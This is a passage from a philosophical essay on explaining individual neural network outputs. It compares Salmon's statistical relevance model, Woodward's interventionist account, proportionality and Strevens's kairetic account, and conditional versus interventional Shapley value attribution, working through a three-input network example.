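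Anyone who can run a network can generate as many cases as they like, which eases the shortage of data. They must still choose the inputs, and the network's weights do not determine that choice. A probability such as "the network outputs 'dense' for 40% of scans" always refers to some population of scans.

### The test applied to the three-input network

For the three-input network, the population is the four equally likely cases described earlier, and the outcome is an output of +1. The input to be explained is X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1, X₃ = 1.

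| Facts given | Share of all cases | Probability of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| none (the base rate) | all | 1/2 |
| X₁ = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₂ = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| X₃ = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X₁ + X₂ = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Taken singly, the values of the two inputs that the network adds are statistically irrelevant to its output, while the value of the input that it multiplies by zero is maximally relevant. X₁ would be relevant at 2, which guarantees an output of +1, or at −2, which guarantees −1, but X₂ is uninformative at both of its values.

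These judgments of relevance depend on the population. If X₂ were always 1, only the first and third of the four cases could occur, and X₁ = 0 would by itself raise the probability from 1/2 to 1, even though the network's weights would be unchanged.

To choose between competing factors, Salmon used a notion of Reichenbach's. D *screens off* C from B within A if

P(B | A, C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C).

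D screens off C from an outcome if C doesn't change the outcome's probability once D is known, but D still changes it once C is known. Suppose a theater company's leading man and leading lady often fall ill on the same evenings because they eat together. His illness is then evidence of hers. But if we already know that both ate spoiled food at lunch, his illness doesn't change the probability of hers, so the meal screens it off. Under Salmon's rule, a screened-off factor has no explanatory value.

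With X₃ = 1 as D and X₁ = 0 as C, the three probabilities are 1, 1 and 1/2. X₃ = 1 therefore screens off X₁ = 0 from the output, and likewise X₂ = 1, even though the network ignores X₃. Anyone who compared the inputs one at a time would keep X₃, which has a weight of zero, and discard X₁ and X₂, which the network uses.

X₃ does not screen off the pair X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1, because the pair also gives a probability of 1. But the pair is too narrow under Salmon's model, like the hexed salt. One of the three remaining cases, X₁ = 2 and X₂ = −1, also has an output of +1, so the remainder is mixed. Merging the cells that have the same probability leaves two cells, one in which X₁ + X₂ is 1 and one in which it is −1.

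These are exactly the cells in which X₃ is 1 and −1. The statistical-relevance explanation of the output is therefore that the prior probability was 1/2, that the population divides into a cell with probability 1 and a cell with probability 0, and that this case belongs to the first. We can describe the first cell by X₃, by X₁ + X₂, or by the target Y, which the network never receives. Every probability is the same under all three descriptions, so we cannot use statistics to determine which one corresponds to what the network computes.

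Salmon wrote that a person with this kind of explanation knows which cases to bet on and at what odds, and he asked what more anyone could want from an explanation. In this case, one could also want to know how the network arrives at its output, because a person who looked only at X₃ would win every bet on the output and still be wrong about that.

The tie depends on X₃ being a perfect copy. In the earlier variant, where X₃ matched Y only 95% of the time, X₁ + X₂ = 1 would still guarantee an output of +1. The sum would screen off X₃, and the statistical test would favour the inputs that the network uses. However, someone would have to think of testing the sum, because if the errors in X₃ were independent of the other inputs, X₃ = 1 would still screen off X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1 individually. Even twenty inputs form more than a million combinations, and each can be summarised in many ways besides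 a sum.

Larger networks have the same difficulty if the input determines the output. For the output "dense", the homogeneous partition always has two cells: the images that the network classifies as dense, with a probability of 1, and the rest, with a probability of 0. Salmon does not allow the outcome to define a cell, so an explanation has to describe the first cell by features of the images. Two descriptions that fit the same images give the output the same probability, so the probabilities provide no basis for ranking them.

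Salmon's model may be better suited to explaining how networks learn. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, report that the information bottleneck framework, a theory of learning in deep networks, corresponds to a generalised form of the model. As Räz describes it, the framework examines the phases of training to help explain how networks generalise to new data. This is a property of the whole function, not the label on one woman's scan. Schuster and Boge add that the framework applies to only a limited class of networks.

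### Tokens drawn at random

A chatbot draws each *token*, a word or piece of a word, at random according to probabilities that its language model computes. Suppose the model gives "harbour" a probability of 0.2 after "The ship sailed into the", and the sampler, the program that makes the draw, picks it. The question is whether anyone can explain why the sampler picked "harbour".

Hempel required a statistical explanation to give its outcome a high probability, so his model cannot explain an unlikely token. It can also fail to explain a passage made up of likely tokens. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of 0.9 given the text before it, the model could perhaps explain every token, but the whole passage had a probability of about 1 in 38,000, which is too low. Hempel recognised that two outcomes may each have a statistical explanation while their combination has none, and regarded this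 as unavoidable. Salmon's model avoids this problem because it sets no minimum probability.

Salmon credited Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, with the point that explanations need not be arguments, and also referred readers to him on improbable events. If both are right, the explanation of "harbour" is that the weights and the text gave it a probability of 0.2, and that tokens with that probability come up a fifth of the time. Salmon's model also requires further probabilities, including the prior probability of "harbour" in some population. If that population is, for example, all the occasions on which the network picks a token, the prior probability is tiny, and the text is relevant because it raises that probability to 0.2. Railton (1978) also thinks that people can understand very improbable events, by bringing them under probabilistic laws.

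These philosophers had physical chance in mind, but a chatbot's sampler usually relies on a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that computes a series of random-looking numbers from a starting number called the *seed*. A simple sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. If "harbour" occupies the stretch from 0.5 to 0.7 and the generator returns 0.61, the sampler picks "harbour". Repeating the run with the same text, seed and software on the same machine should give 0.61 and "harbour" again.

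The seed is statistically relevant because adding it to the listed factors splits the cell in which the token has a probability of 0.2 into one where the probability is 1 and one where it is 0. Hempel's account can now explain the token by deducing it. Railton remarks that in a deterministic universe there would be no problem of explaining chance phenomena, and the same is true of a deterministic sampler.

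Salmon discussed a close parallel, the coin toss. Someone who knew exactly how a coin left the thumb could predict how it would land, but nobody can make the measurements in practice. He called such a class of tosses *practically homogeneous*. His model requires real homogeneity, so for a sampler with a seed, an explanation that stopped at a probability of 0.2 would be incomplete even if nobody had recorded the seed. He also allowed a weaker version, which requires only that nobody know how to divide the class further. By that standard, 0.2 could be the final figure for a user who doesn't know there is a seed, but not for the engineer who set it.

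The seed also weakens the case for accepting explanations that give the outcome a low probability. In Salmon's model, the facts that explain "harbour" would equally have explained "port" if the sampler had picked that instead. Many people find it odd that the same facts can explain incompatible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the defence that nothing further distinguishes the two outcomes of a truly indeterministic process. With a pseudorandom generator, however, the seed distinguishes them. Salmon later argued in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* that restricting explanation to deductive cases is untenable when physics strongly suggests that the universe is indeterministic. That argument applies to uranium decay, and perhaps to a sampler that takes its random numbers from physical noise, but it gives no reason to leave a known seed out of an explanation.

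Still, most people who asked why the chatbot wrote "harbour" would find the seed, 4071, an unsatisfying answer, because the number has no particular connection to harbours. The seed explains why the sampler picked "harbour" this time and not "port". The probabilities themselves, a fifth for "harbour" and almost zero for "giraffe", depend on the text and the weights. Only the explanation of these probabilities concerns the network, since they are its output and anyone with the weights can deduce them. An engineer investigating a harmful reply may need both the seed, to reproduce the reply, and the probability, to estimate how often other users will see it.

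### The barometer and Salmon's turn to causes

The standard objection to Salmon's model uses an example from Michael Scriven. A storm usually follows a sudden drop in a barometer's reading. The drop is statistically relevant to the storm but does not cause it, and according to Scriven, the drop does not explain the storm.

Salmon replied that a widespread fall in atmospheric pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm. On days when the pressure falls, storms are equally likely whether or not this barometer drops. The reading does not screen off the fall in pressure, because a barometer can malfunction or someone can tamper with it. Salmon concluded that his model could reject mere symptoms without using the concept of a cause. He conceded that symptoms seem to have some explanatory value for people who do not yet know they are only symptoms.

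His reply works only if the barometer is sometimes wrong. If the reading dropped on exactly the days when the pressure fell, the two would give the same probability of a storm, so neither would screen off the other. X₃ is a perfect barometer in this sense, because it always tracks the output but has no effect on it.

Salmon ran into a related problem when he tried to show that explanations run from earlier events to later ones. Suppose that both actors fall ill after the spoiled meal and the theatre cancels the performance. The meal should explain their illness and the cancellation should not, so the meal ought to screen off the cancellation. It does not do so in ordinary records, because spoiled food makes people ill only some of the time, and the cancellation is further evidence that these two fell ill. Salmon wrote that "at this point experiment must be admitted". If the managers sometimes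 sent on substitutes and sometimes cancelled for no reason, regardless of the cast's health, the cancellation would no longer be evidence of the illness.

The result then holds, but its probabilities are those that would hold if someone deliberately controlled whether the performance took place, rather than those of the original population. To know which experiment to run, we must already have some idea of what it means to change one thing without changing its usual causes.

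Salmon said in 1971 that he would have serious misgivings about his model if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms. Later work has shown that statistical relevance leaves causal structure largely undetermined, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. Suppose a fall in pressure causes both a barometer's drop and a storm. The drop and the storm will be correlated, and the pressure will screen off one from the other. A chain in which the barometer's drop caused the pressure to fall, and the fall caused the storm, would produce the same pattern. A person could not tell the two structures apart from that pattern alone, but could do so by forcing the barometer's needle down and watching the sky. Salmon's causal-mechanical schema was his attempt to supply the causal information that such statistics leave out.

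## Causal relevance and the choice of intervention

James Woodward defines causes by what experiments, such as forcing a barometer's needle down, would show. On his *interventionist* account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) applied this idea to explanation, holding that to explain an outcome is to show what it depends on. Unlike Salmon in 1971, Woodward doesn't hope to analyze causation in statistical terms.

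### What counts as an intervention

Suppose the pressure falls on 30% of days, a storm follows on 80% of those days and on no others, and a barometer drops exactly when the pressure falls. Someone who sees the needle drop should expect a storm with a probability of 0.8. Now suppose someone tosses a coin every morning and forces the needle down whenever it lands heads. Storms will follow on about 24% of those mornings, which is how often they occur anyway. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the word "do" to mark a value that someone has set rather than observed:

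P(storm | drop) = 0.8

P(storm | do(drop)) = 0.24

The needle therefore fails the causal test, even though it is a perfect barometer.

Some ways of moving the needle would give the wrong result. If the experimenter checked the pressure every morning and forced the needle down only when the pressure was falling, storms would still follow the drops. A drug trial can mislead in another way, because patients may recover thanks to the expectation that comes with being treated, even if the drug itself does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which Woodward wrote, uses these cases to motivate four conditions. An event I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

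- I alone fixes the value of X, overriding X's usual causes;
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the placebo effect does;
- nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X, as the pressure does when the experimenter consults it;
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from X to Y.

None of the conditions mentions people. A natural event can be an intervention if it has the right causal history.

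Critics object that the account is circular, since every condition is about causes. Woodward grants that it cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal, but replies that one can check the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y. Checking them requires other causal knowledge, such as whether the coin affects the weather. For a network, this knowledge is usually easy to get, because an engineer who overwrites one number in memory can check that nothing else changed.

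### What would have happened otherwise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) breaks an interventionist explanation into three parts. The first is a true causal generalisation that gives the effect as a function of the cause, E = *f*(C). The second is the actual value of C, from which the actual value of E follows. These two parts resemble Hempel's deductive argument. The third part, which is new, is that the generalisation must also give the values E would have taken if C had been different. Woodward calls questions about these values *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*.

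The pill and the hex fail the third part, because the man still would not have become pregnant without the pill and the salt would still have dissolved without the hex. The rival deduction about the three-input network, which started from "the output is +1 whenever X₃ is +1", also fails it, because setting X₃ to −1 would leave the output at +1.

A generalisation can pass the test of causal relevance without being a law. Hooke's law, that a spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched, fails once the spring has been overstretched. Woodward still counts it as causal because it correctly describes the results of interventions within a certain range. He calls this property *invariance*, and it comes in degrees. For the three-input network, "the output equals X₁ + X₂" holds however anyone sets the inputs. "The output equals Y" is like Hooke's law in that it holds under only some interventions.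 If Y and X₂ produce X₁ in the world, it still holds when someone changes Y, but fails when someone changes X₁ alone. "The output equals X₃" fails under every intervention that changes X₃.

Interventionism also differs from Salmon's causal-mechanical schema on what can be a cause. A gardener who fails to water a plant transmits nothing to it, so on a strict process view the failure does not cause the plant's death. On Woodward's view it does, because watering would have kept the plant alive. Similarly, X₁ is 0 in the case to be explained and adds nothing to the sum, but had it been −2, the output would have been −1.

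### Jack's unexpected diagnosis

In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) argues that all attempts to interpret a model's outputs pose causal questions. In his example, a model diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms and does not fit the usual profile, and the treatment is aggressive and possibly dangerous. When he and his doctor ask why the model made this diagnosis, the company that licenses the software tells them to accept it because the model is very accurate.

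Watson thinks most people would find this reply unsatisfactory. Based on Woodward's conditions, he says a better one would describe the model correctly, cite facts about Jack that were enough to produce the diagnosis, and name a change to those facts that would have produced a different diagnosis. Someone with access to the model could copy Jack's data, lower only the heart rate and run the model again. If the diagnosis disappears, Watson concludes that heart rate was causally responsible for it.

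This describes methods that alter inputs and rerun the model very well, but "all" is harder to defend. Watson suggests that Jack could also learn the answer from another patient who is medically similar but received a different diagnosis. Two real patients usually differ in many ways, though, so the comparison singles out heart rate only if someone has checked that the other differences don't matter. The reply that radiologists had labelled similar training images as dense fits Watson's pattern even less, because it doesn't identify what would have changed the output, unless the speaker also means that training on different labels would have produced a network that classified this scan differently.

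Watson also explains why causal questions about models can be much easier to answer than causal questions about people. When a patient takes a drug, no one can observe what would have happened without it. But if a model is fixed, deterministic and available to query, anyone can run it on Jack's data with the heart rate at 90 and again at 60, keeping everything else the same.

This is no longer easy if Jack wants to know why he has the disease. Watson places that question at the *system level* and questions about the algorithm's diagnosis at the *model level*. He holds that the right level depends on the purpose. Someone who suspects that the model misdiagnosed Jack because of his race should study the model, while a doctor who trusts the diagnosis and hopes to find a new biological marker should study the disease.

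### Two interventions on the same input

Watson's levels differ in whether the outcome to be explained is the diagnosis or the disease. But a causal claim can be ambiguous even when everyone agrees that the outcome is the network's output.

An *input-level intervention* changes one input to the network and holds the others fixed. An *upstream intervention* changes a quantity in the world and lets the other inputs change in response before they enter the network. In the three-input network, X₂ could represent a disturbance, such as a hum in a room, and X₁ the instrument's reading, Y − X₂. In the case to be explained, X₁ is 0, X₂ is 1 and the output is +1.

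For the input-level test, someone waits until the numbers are in memory and overwrites X₂ with −1. X₁ stays at 0, because a stored number does not respond to changes in another stored number. The output becomes

0 + (−1) = −1.

For the upstream test, someone changes the disturbance itself to −1 while the signal Y remains +1. The instrument then reads X₁ = 1 − (−1) = 2, and the output is

2 + (−1) = +1.

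X₂ is a cause of the output by the first test but not by the second. Both changes can meet Woodward's four conditions. The last condition allows X₁ to change in the upstream case because X₁ then lies on a path from the disturbance to the output.

| Change | Output after input-level intervention | Output after upstream intervention |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ from 0 to −2 | −1 | −1 |
| **X₂ from 1 to −1** | **−1** | **+1** |
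| X₃ from 1 to −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Y from +1 to −1 | not an input | −1 |

The tests give matching results for X₁ and for X₃ because neither variable affects the other inputs. Y passes the upstream test even though it is not an input, because changing it to −1 makes X₁ equal −2.

Woodward's distinction between total and direct causes describes the position of X₂. Changing a *total cause* would alter the effect after all the consequences of the change had occurred, while changing a *direct cause* would alter the effect if every other variable were held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a structure in which a cause acts along two routes that cancel. Here, the direct route from the disturbance to the output has a strength of 1 and the route through X₁ has a strength of −1 × 1 = −1, so they add up to 0. The disturbance is therefore a direct cause of the output but not a total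 cause. Whether "X₂ caused the output" is true is not settled until the speaker specifies the intervention.

The network's weights and the table of possible cases don't determine the upstream verdict. The equation X₁ = Y − X₂ can be rearranged as X₂ = Y − X₁, and both fit all four cases. If X₂ responded to X₁ instead, setting X₂ to −1 would leave X₁ at 0, and the output would be −1. A copy of the network is therefore enough to test an input-level claim, but testing an upstream claim requires evidence about the world.

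A different weakness of the input-level test is that it can produce inputs that never occur. Overwriting X₂ gives 0, −1 and 1, which is not among the four possible cases. The three-input network adds these values as it would any others, but a trained network may respond erratically to data unlike anything in its training. Watson reports an example by Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch in which shuffling patients' pregnancy status makes a model give predictions about pregnant men. Such predictions still show how the model behaves, but they may not help anyone understand its output for a real patient.

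Which test someone needs depends on what they plan to do. If the refused loan applicant gets a raise and takes on a larger mortgage because of it, both numbers on her next application will change and the model may refuse her again, so she needs to know the upstream effect. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses salary at all needs to know the input-level effect.

### When almost everything is a cause

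Choosing an intervention removes X₃ from the explanation of a small network's output, but it removes very little from the explanation of the density network's output for a mammogram. The density network has about 11 million weights, and a small change to almost any weight or pixel would slightly shift its score for "dense". Almost all the weights and pixels are therefore causes of the score by Woodward's definition. A record of the whole computation would list these causes accurately but wouldn't help the patient understand the score.

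It helps to explain the label, which is what the patient asked about, instead of the exact score, because most tiny changes don't alter the label. Causes can also be too specific. In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too, so "because it was scarlet" is too specific. "Because it was coloured" is too general, as the pigeon ignores blue. Yablo calls a cause *proportional* to its effect when it includes what the effect needed and no more, which here is the triangle's being red. Woodward explains the idea in terms of interventions. On his account, a well-chosen cause shows which changes would alter the effect and leaves out distinctions that make no difference to it.

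Michael Strevens reaches a similar result differently in his *kairetic* account. He starts with a full description of the causal influences on an event, stated as premises that together entail it. He then removes every premise the entailment doesn't need and replaces the others with weaker ones that still suffice. For a shattered window, the full description would include the rock's exact shape and path. Most of those details affect only how the glass broke, so an explanation of why it broke at all omits them.

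A made-up image classifier shows how this works. Its input has eight pixels, four in the upper half and four in the lower, with brightness values from 0 to 10. Each upper pixel has a weight of 1 and each lower pixel a weight of 0.1, and the output is "dense" if the weighted sum exceeds 20. In one image the upper pixels are 8, 7, 9 and 8, and the lower pixels are 2, 3, 1 and 2. The weighted sum is 32 + 0.8 = 32.8, so the output is "dense".

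Every pixel is a cause of the score, but no single pixel is a cause of the label if the others stay fixed and brightness stays within its range. Blacking out even the brightest pixel leaves a score of 23.8 and doesn't change the label, though blacking out any two upper pixels would.

Strevens's procedure starts with all eight values. The lower pixels can only add between 0 and 4 to the score, so "dense" follows without them and the procedure removes them. It then replaces the exact values of the upper pixels with the weaker statement that they add up to more than 20. The resulting explanation is that the upper half of the image was this bright, and that any such image counts as "dense". This resembles the second reply to the woman in the opening example, but it includes a precise threshold and a derivation.

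Proportionality gives a slightly different threshold. With the lower pixels as they are in this image, the label would change only if the upper total fell to 19.2 or below. An upper total of 19.5 would still yield "dense", because the lower pixels contribute 0.8. Strevens's version is a little less exact because it leaves out the lower pixels, which are needed to determine exactly which changes would have mattered.

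Units inside a network can be grouped in the same way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network with thirteen variables: four inputs, eight hidden units in two layers, and an output. They compare it with a simpler circuit of seven variables. The circuit computes whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and then whether those two results agree.

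In the network, one hidden unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. If each input is 0 or 1, both units have an activation of 0 when the inputs match, and one of them has an activation of 1 when they don't. The next layer gives both units the same weights, so it makes no difference which of them is active. An explanation of the output can therefore include the mismatch in the first pair and omit the two activations.

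Geiger and colleagues call such a simplification a *causal abstraction* and place a strict condition on it. Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the simpler terms must give the same answer as intervening on the simpler model directly. A label for a group of units must therefore be more than plausible, and people must be able to use it to predict what happens when someone changes the units' activations. A causal abstraction is not necessarily short, however. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the network is itself a causal model, so a highly complex abstraction of it would have little point. Researchers therefore also look for *minimality*, meaning that an explanation contains no unnecessary parts.

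### Objections to leaving detail out

Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that Woodward's account, taken literally, implies that the most detailed explanation available is the best. If a good explanation lets people answer many what-if questions, then a list of all eight pixels is better than a statement about the upper half, because the list also covers changes to the lower pixels. Elliott Sober goes further and holds that extra detail never damages an explanation and at worst makes it explain too much.

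One answer, which Woodward has discussed, is that a coarse variable can screen off finer ones. In the eight-pixel classifier, the four upper pixels have equal weights, so once someone knows their total, learning their individual values reveals nothing more about the score. An explanation can therefore give the total alone without losing relevant information. In a trained network, the screening off will usually be approximate at best, and somebody then has to decide how much error is acceptable.

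The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Sober with one of his own examples. He would say that particular carcinogens explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. The entry replies that each carcinogen makes a difference to only a narrow subset of cases, while smoking makes a difference to most of them. This reply seems right for explaining why lung cancer is common among smokers. It is less convincing for a single patient, whose cancer may be due to one particular substance, and explaining a single output is more like explaining that patient's cancer. According to the same entry, interventionists also deny that an explanation becomes deeper just by covering more cases. The better reason to say "the upper half was bright" is that the label depended on that, whether or not the same is true of other scans.

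Proportionality also depends on which alternatives are considered. If the only other card the pigeon could have seen was blue, "scarlet" marks the difference between pecking and not pecking as well as "red" does. Similarly, if the only alternative to the woman's scan is a completely black image, the scan's exact pixel values explain the classifier's label as well as "bright" does. Someone has to specify a range of alternative images before "bright" can count as better than "exactly this bright", because the network does not determine that range.

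Strevens's procedure can weaken a premise too far. "The upper total exceeds 20" is not the weakest premise that guarantees "dense". An image with an upper total of 19 and a lower total of 30 has a score of 22 and also counts as "dense", so a still weaker premise would say only that the weighted sum exceeds 20, which restates the rule for the label. In a large network, the equivalent premise would be that the image is one of those the network classifies as dense, which doesn't explain why the network classified it that way.

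Strevens blocks such premises by requiring *cohesion*. He does not accept "either a rock or a sonic boom hit it" as an explanation of why a window shattered, because the two processes are too different in terms of fundamental physics. Critics find this standard vague. They also point out that ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations for many kinds of predator and prey, apparently without concern for the physical differences between the animals. Strevens replies that scientists may set such differences aside as a presupposed *framework*, though he thinks the explanation would be deeper if it included them.

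When explaining an image's label, fundamental physics is unlikely to be the right standard for deciding which inputs belong together. One substitute is the distance between pixel values, but shifting a photograph slightly to the left can change almost every pixel even though the picture looks the same to a person. Another is the distance between internal activations. This measure might group the original and shifted photographs together, but it might also group images that look unrelated to a person and have the same effect on the later layers. The choice of measure affects which descriptions count as cohesive, and so how much detail Strevens's procedure can remove.

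## Inputs on which the two tests disagree

In the three-input network, X₃ is statistically relevant to the output but causally irrelevant. Feature attribution methods give every input a score, so they have to treat such inputs as either relevant or irrelevant. Many of them compute a *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among cooperating players. To explain an output, these methods treat the inputs as the players and divide among them the difference between that output and the network's average output.

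The calculation requires the expected output when only some of the inputs are known. Researchers compute this expected output in two ways, which give X₃ very different scores.

### How the Shapley value divides the credit

Suppose someone learns the inputs one at a time and updates the expected output after each. An input's credit is the change in the expected output at the moment they learn its value. This depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write out the formula for three players. Let v(1,2) be the expected output when only X₁ and X₂ are known, and v(∅) the average output. The credit for X₁ is then

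1/3·[v(1) − v(∅)] + 1/6·[v(1,2) − v(2)] + 1/6·[v(1,3) − v(3)] + 1/3·[v(1,2,3) − v(2,3)]

The first and last terms have a weight of 1/3 because X₁ comes first in two of the six orders and last in two others. With 30 inputs, the formula would need more than a billion values of v, so software estimates the result from a sample.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The credits add up to the whole amount.
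- Two players who always make the same difference get the same credit.
- A player who never makes a difference gets none.
- If the players play two games, their credits for the combined game are the sums of their credits for each.

These conditions settle how to divide the credit once v is given, but they do not define v for a network. It has two common definitions:

- The *conditional* version averages the output over the cases in the population that share the known values.
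- The *interventional* version sets the known inputs to their values, draws the remaining inputs from the population without regard to the known ones, and averages the output. Many papers call this version "marginal".

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent. The inputs to the three-input network are not independent, so the two definitions disagree there.

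### Both versions for the marked case

The input is X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1, X₃ = 1, the output is +1, and the average output is 0, so the credit given to the three inputs adds up to 1.

| Known inputs | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ | 0 | 1 |
| X₃ | 1 | 0 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ and X₃ | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ and X₃ | 1 | 1 |
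| all three | 1 | 1 |

The row for X₂ shows how the two columns can differ. Two of the four possible cases have X₂ = 1, and their outputs are +1 and −1, so the conditional average is 0. For the interventional average, X₂ stays at 1 while X₁ takes its value from each of the four cases in turn: 0, 2, −2 and 0. The outputs are then 1, 3, −1 and 1, so the interventional average is 1.

In the conditional column, the expected output jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as either X₃ or both of the other inputs are known. The jump happens when X₃ becomes known in four of the six orders, when X₁ does only in the order X₂, X₁, X₃, and when X₂ does only in the order X₁, X₂, X₃. The conditional Shapley values of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. In the interventional column, the jump happens when X₂ becomes known in every order, so the values are 0, 1 and 0.

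There is a shortcut for the interventional values of a network that only adds weighted inputs. Each input's credit is its weight times the distance of its value from its average:

- X₁: 1 × (0 − 0) = 0
- X₂: 1 × (1 − 0) = 1
- X₃: 0 × (1 − 0) = 0

X₁ and X₃ both get zero credit. X₃ would get zero at any value because its weight is zero. X₁ gets zero because its value equals its average, even though changing it would change the output. With X₂ at 1, changing X₁ to 2 would raise the output by 2, and changing it to −2 would lower the output by 2, flipping it to −1. These two effects cancel in the average.

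Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, accept this consequence, saying that an input at its average value certainly does not contribute to the output's deviation from the average. This reasonably answers "Why is this output higher than usual?", but the zero does not show that changing X₁ would have left the output the same. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an input that influences the output gets little or no credit because its contributions to different sets of known inputs cancel.

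### Credit for an input the network ignores

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version with a function of two inputs, which are each 0 or 1 and always equal. The function returns the first input and ignores the second. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1/2 above average. The conditional version gives each input 1/4, while the interventional version gives the whole 1/2 to the first input, the only one the function uses.

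Their general argument depends on distinguishing a feature of an object from the number entered into the algorithm. An applicant's real income may affect her debts, but the income field does not affect the debt field. They say the only causal knowledge needed to explain the output is that the algorithm's inputs cause it. Anyone who can run the algorithm can perform an input-level intervention by setting some inputs, letting the others vary as they usually do, and averaging the output over the values of those others.

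The argument was partly a warning about SHAP, a popular software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Lundberg and Lee defined their scores by the conditional version but computed the interventional one because it was easier, and justified this by assuming that the inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues concluded that Lundberg and Lee should have defined the scores by the interventional version too, and that researchers who changed SHAP to follow its definition more closely were making it worse.

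Aas and colleagues, who were among those researchers, hold that v should resemble the output's value when only some of the inputs are known. The conditional average is a good choice for this because it is the prediction that minimises the expected squared error. In their view, ignoring the dependence between inputs can make an explanation very wrong, even for a linear model. They report that their method comes closer to the true Shapley values, but by "true" they mean the conditional ones, so this result does not show that the conditional version is the right target.

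The conditional version measures how much a person learns about the output from each input, so it favours X₃, as Salmon's statistical test does. The network that outputs X₃ and ignores the other two inputs would have the same conditional values, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, because its outputs are the same in all four cases. Its interventional values would be 0, 0 and 1. Conditional values therefore cannot show which of the two networks is running.

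### Redundant columns and impossible inputs

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) finds a fault in each version of the Shapley value and calls the choice between them a catch-22.

They object to the conditional version because adding a redundant column to the data changes every input's credit. If an explanation of the three-input network covers only X₁ and X₂, each gets a conditional value of 1/2. Including X₃, which the network does not use, reduces each to 1/6. Adding a second copy of Y, also unused, reduces each to 1/12, and the two copies then share 5/6 of the credit. The network's computation does not change. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model could disagree for this reason, if a sensitive attribute has a perfect proxy and only one of the auditors includes it.

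Frye and colleagues propose averaging only over orders that place causes before their effects, which would give no credit to a redundant column that is an effect of another input. In the three-input network, X₂ affects X₁, so only the orders with X₂ before X₁ would count. The credits would be 1/3 for X₁, 0 for X₂ and 2/3 for X₃. X₃ would still get credit because it copies Y, which is not an input.

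The interventional version can run the network on inputs that never occur, a common fault of input-level tests. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Holding the first two fixed and drawing the third at random produces rows in which the product is wrong. In the three-input network, two of the four runs used to compute the interventional value for X₂ have impossible inputs, and one of those two runs gives an output of 3.

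This can distort the credits badly. Any network with weights *a*, *a* and 1 − *a* outputs Y in every case that can occur, and for the marked case its interventional values are 0, *a* and 1 − *a*. With *a* = 5, X₂ gets 5 and X₃ gets −4. These values correctly describe the network's arithmetic, but a reader might think the two inputs had large opposing effects, when X₂ and X₃ are unrelated in the data and the output could only have been +1 or −1. People can also exploit this weakness to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that a SHAP method generates, so that the explanations look fair.

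For explaining a single output, the fault in the conditional values is more serious than the fault in the interventional values. A redundant column changes the conditional values without changing anything about the network. The interventional values may be strange if the network behaves strangely on impossible inputs, but they still depend on what the network computes.

A third version, introduced by Heskes and colleagues in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), intervenes upstream of the network's inputs instead of on the inputs themselves. It can split an input's total effect into a direct and an indirect part. In the three-input network, setting only X₂ to 1 leaves the average output at 0, because X₁ adjusts and cancels the change. The average reaches 1 only when both X₁ and X₂ are set, so each gets 1/2 and X₃ gets nothing. These are arguably the most sensible credits for this case, but computing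 them requires knowing how the inputs affect one another. The method still uses some impossible inputs, because when X₁ is set to 0, X₂ and Y can take values that would otherwise have made X₁ equal 2 or −2.

### Letting the use decide

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which both creators of SHAP co-wrote, argues that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the application. It recommends the interventional version for learning about a particular model and the conditional version for learning about the world.

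An experiment on credit data supports being true to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by each of two versions of the Shapley value, then set the top-ranked inputs to their averages one after another, up to ten. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the other.

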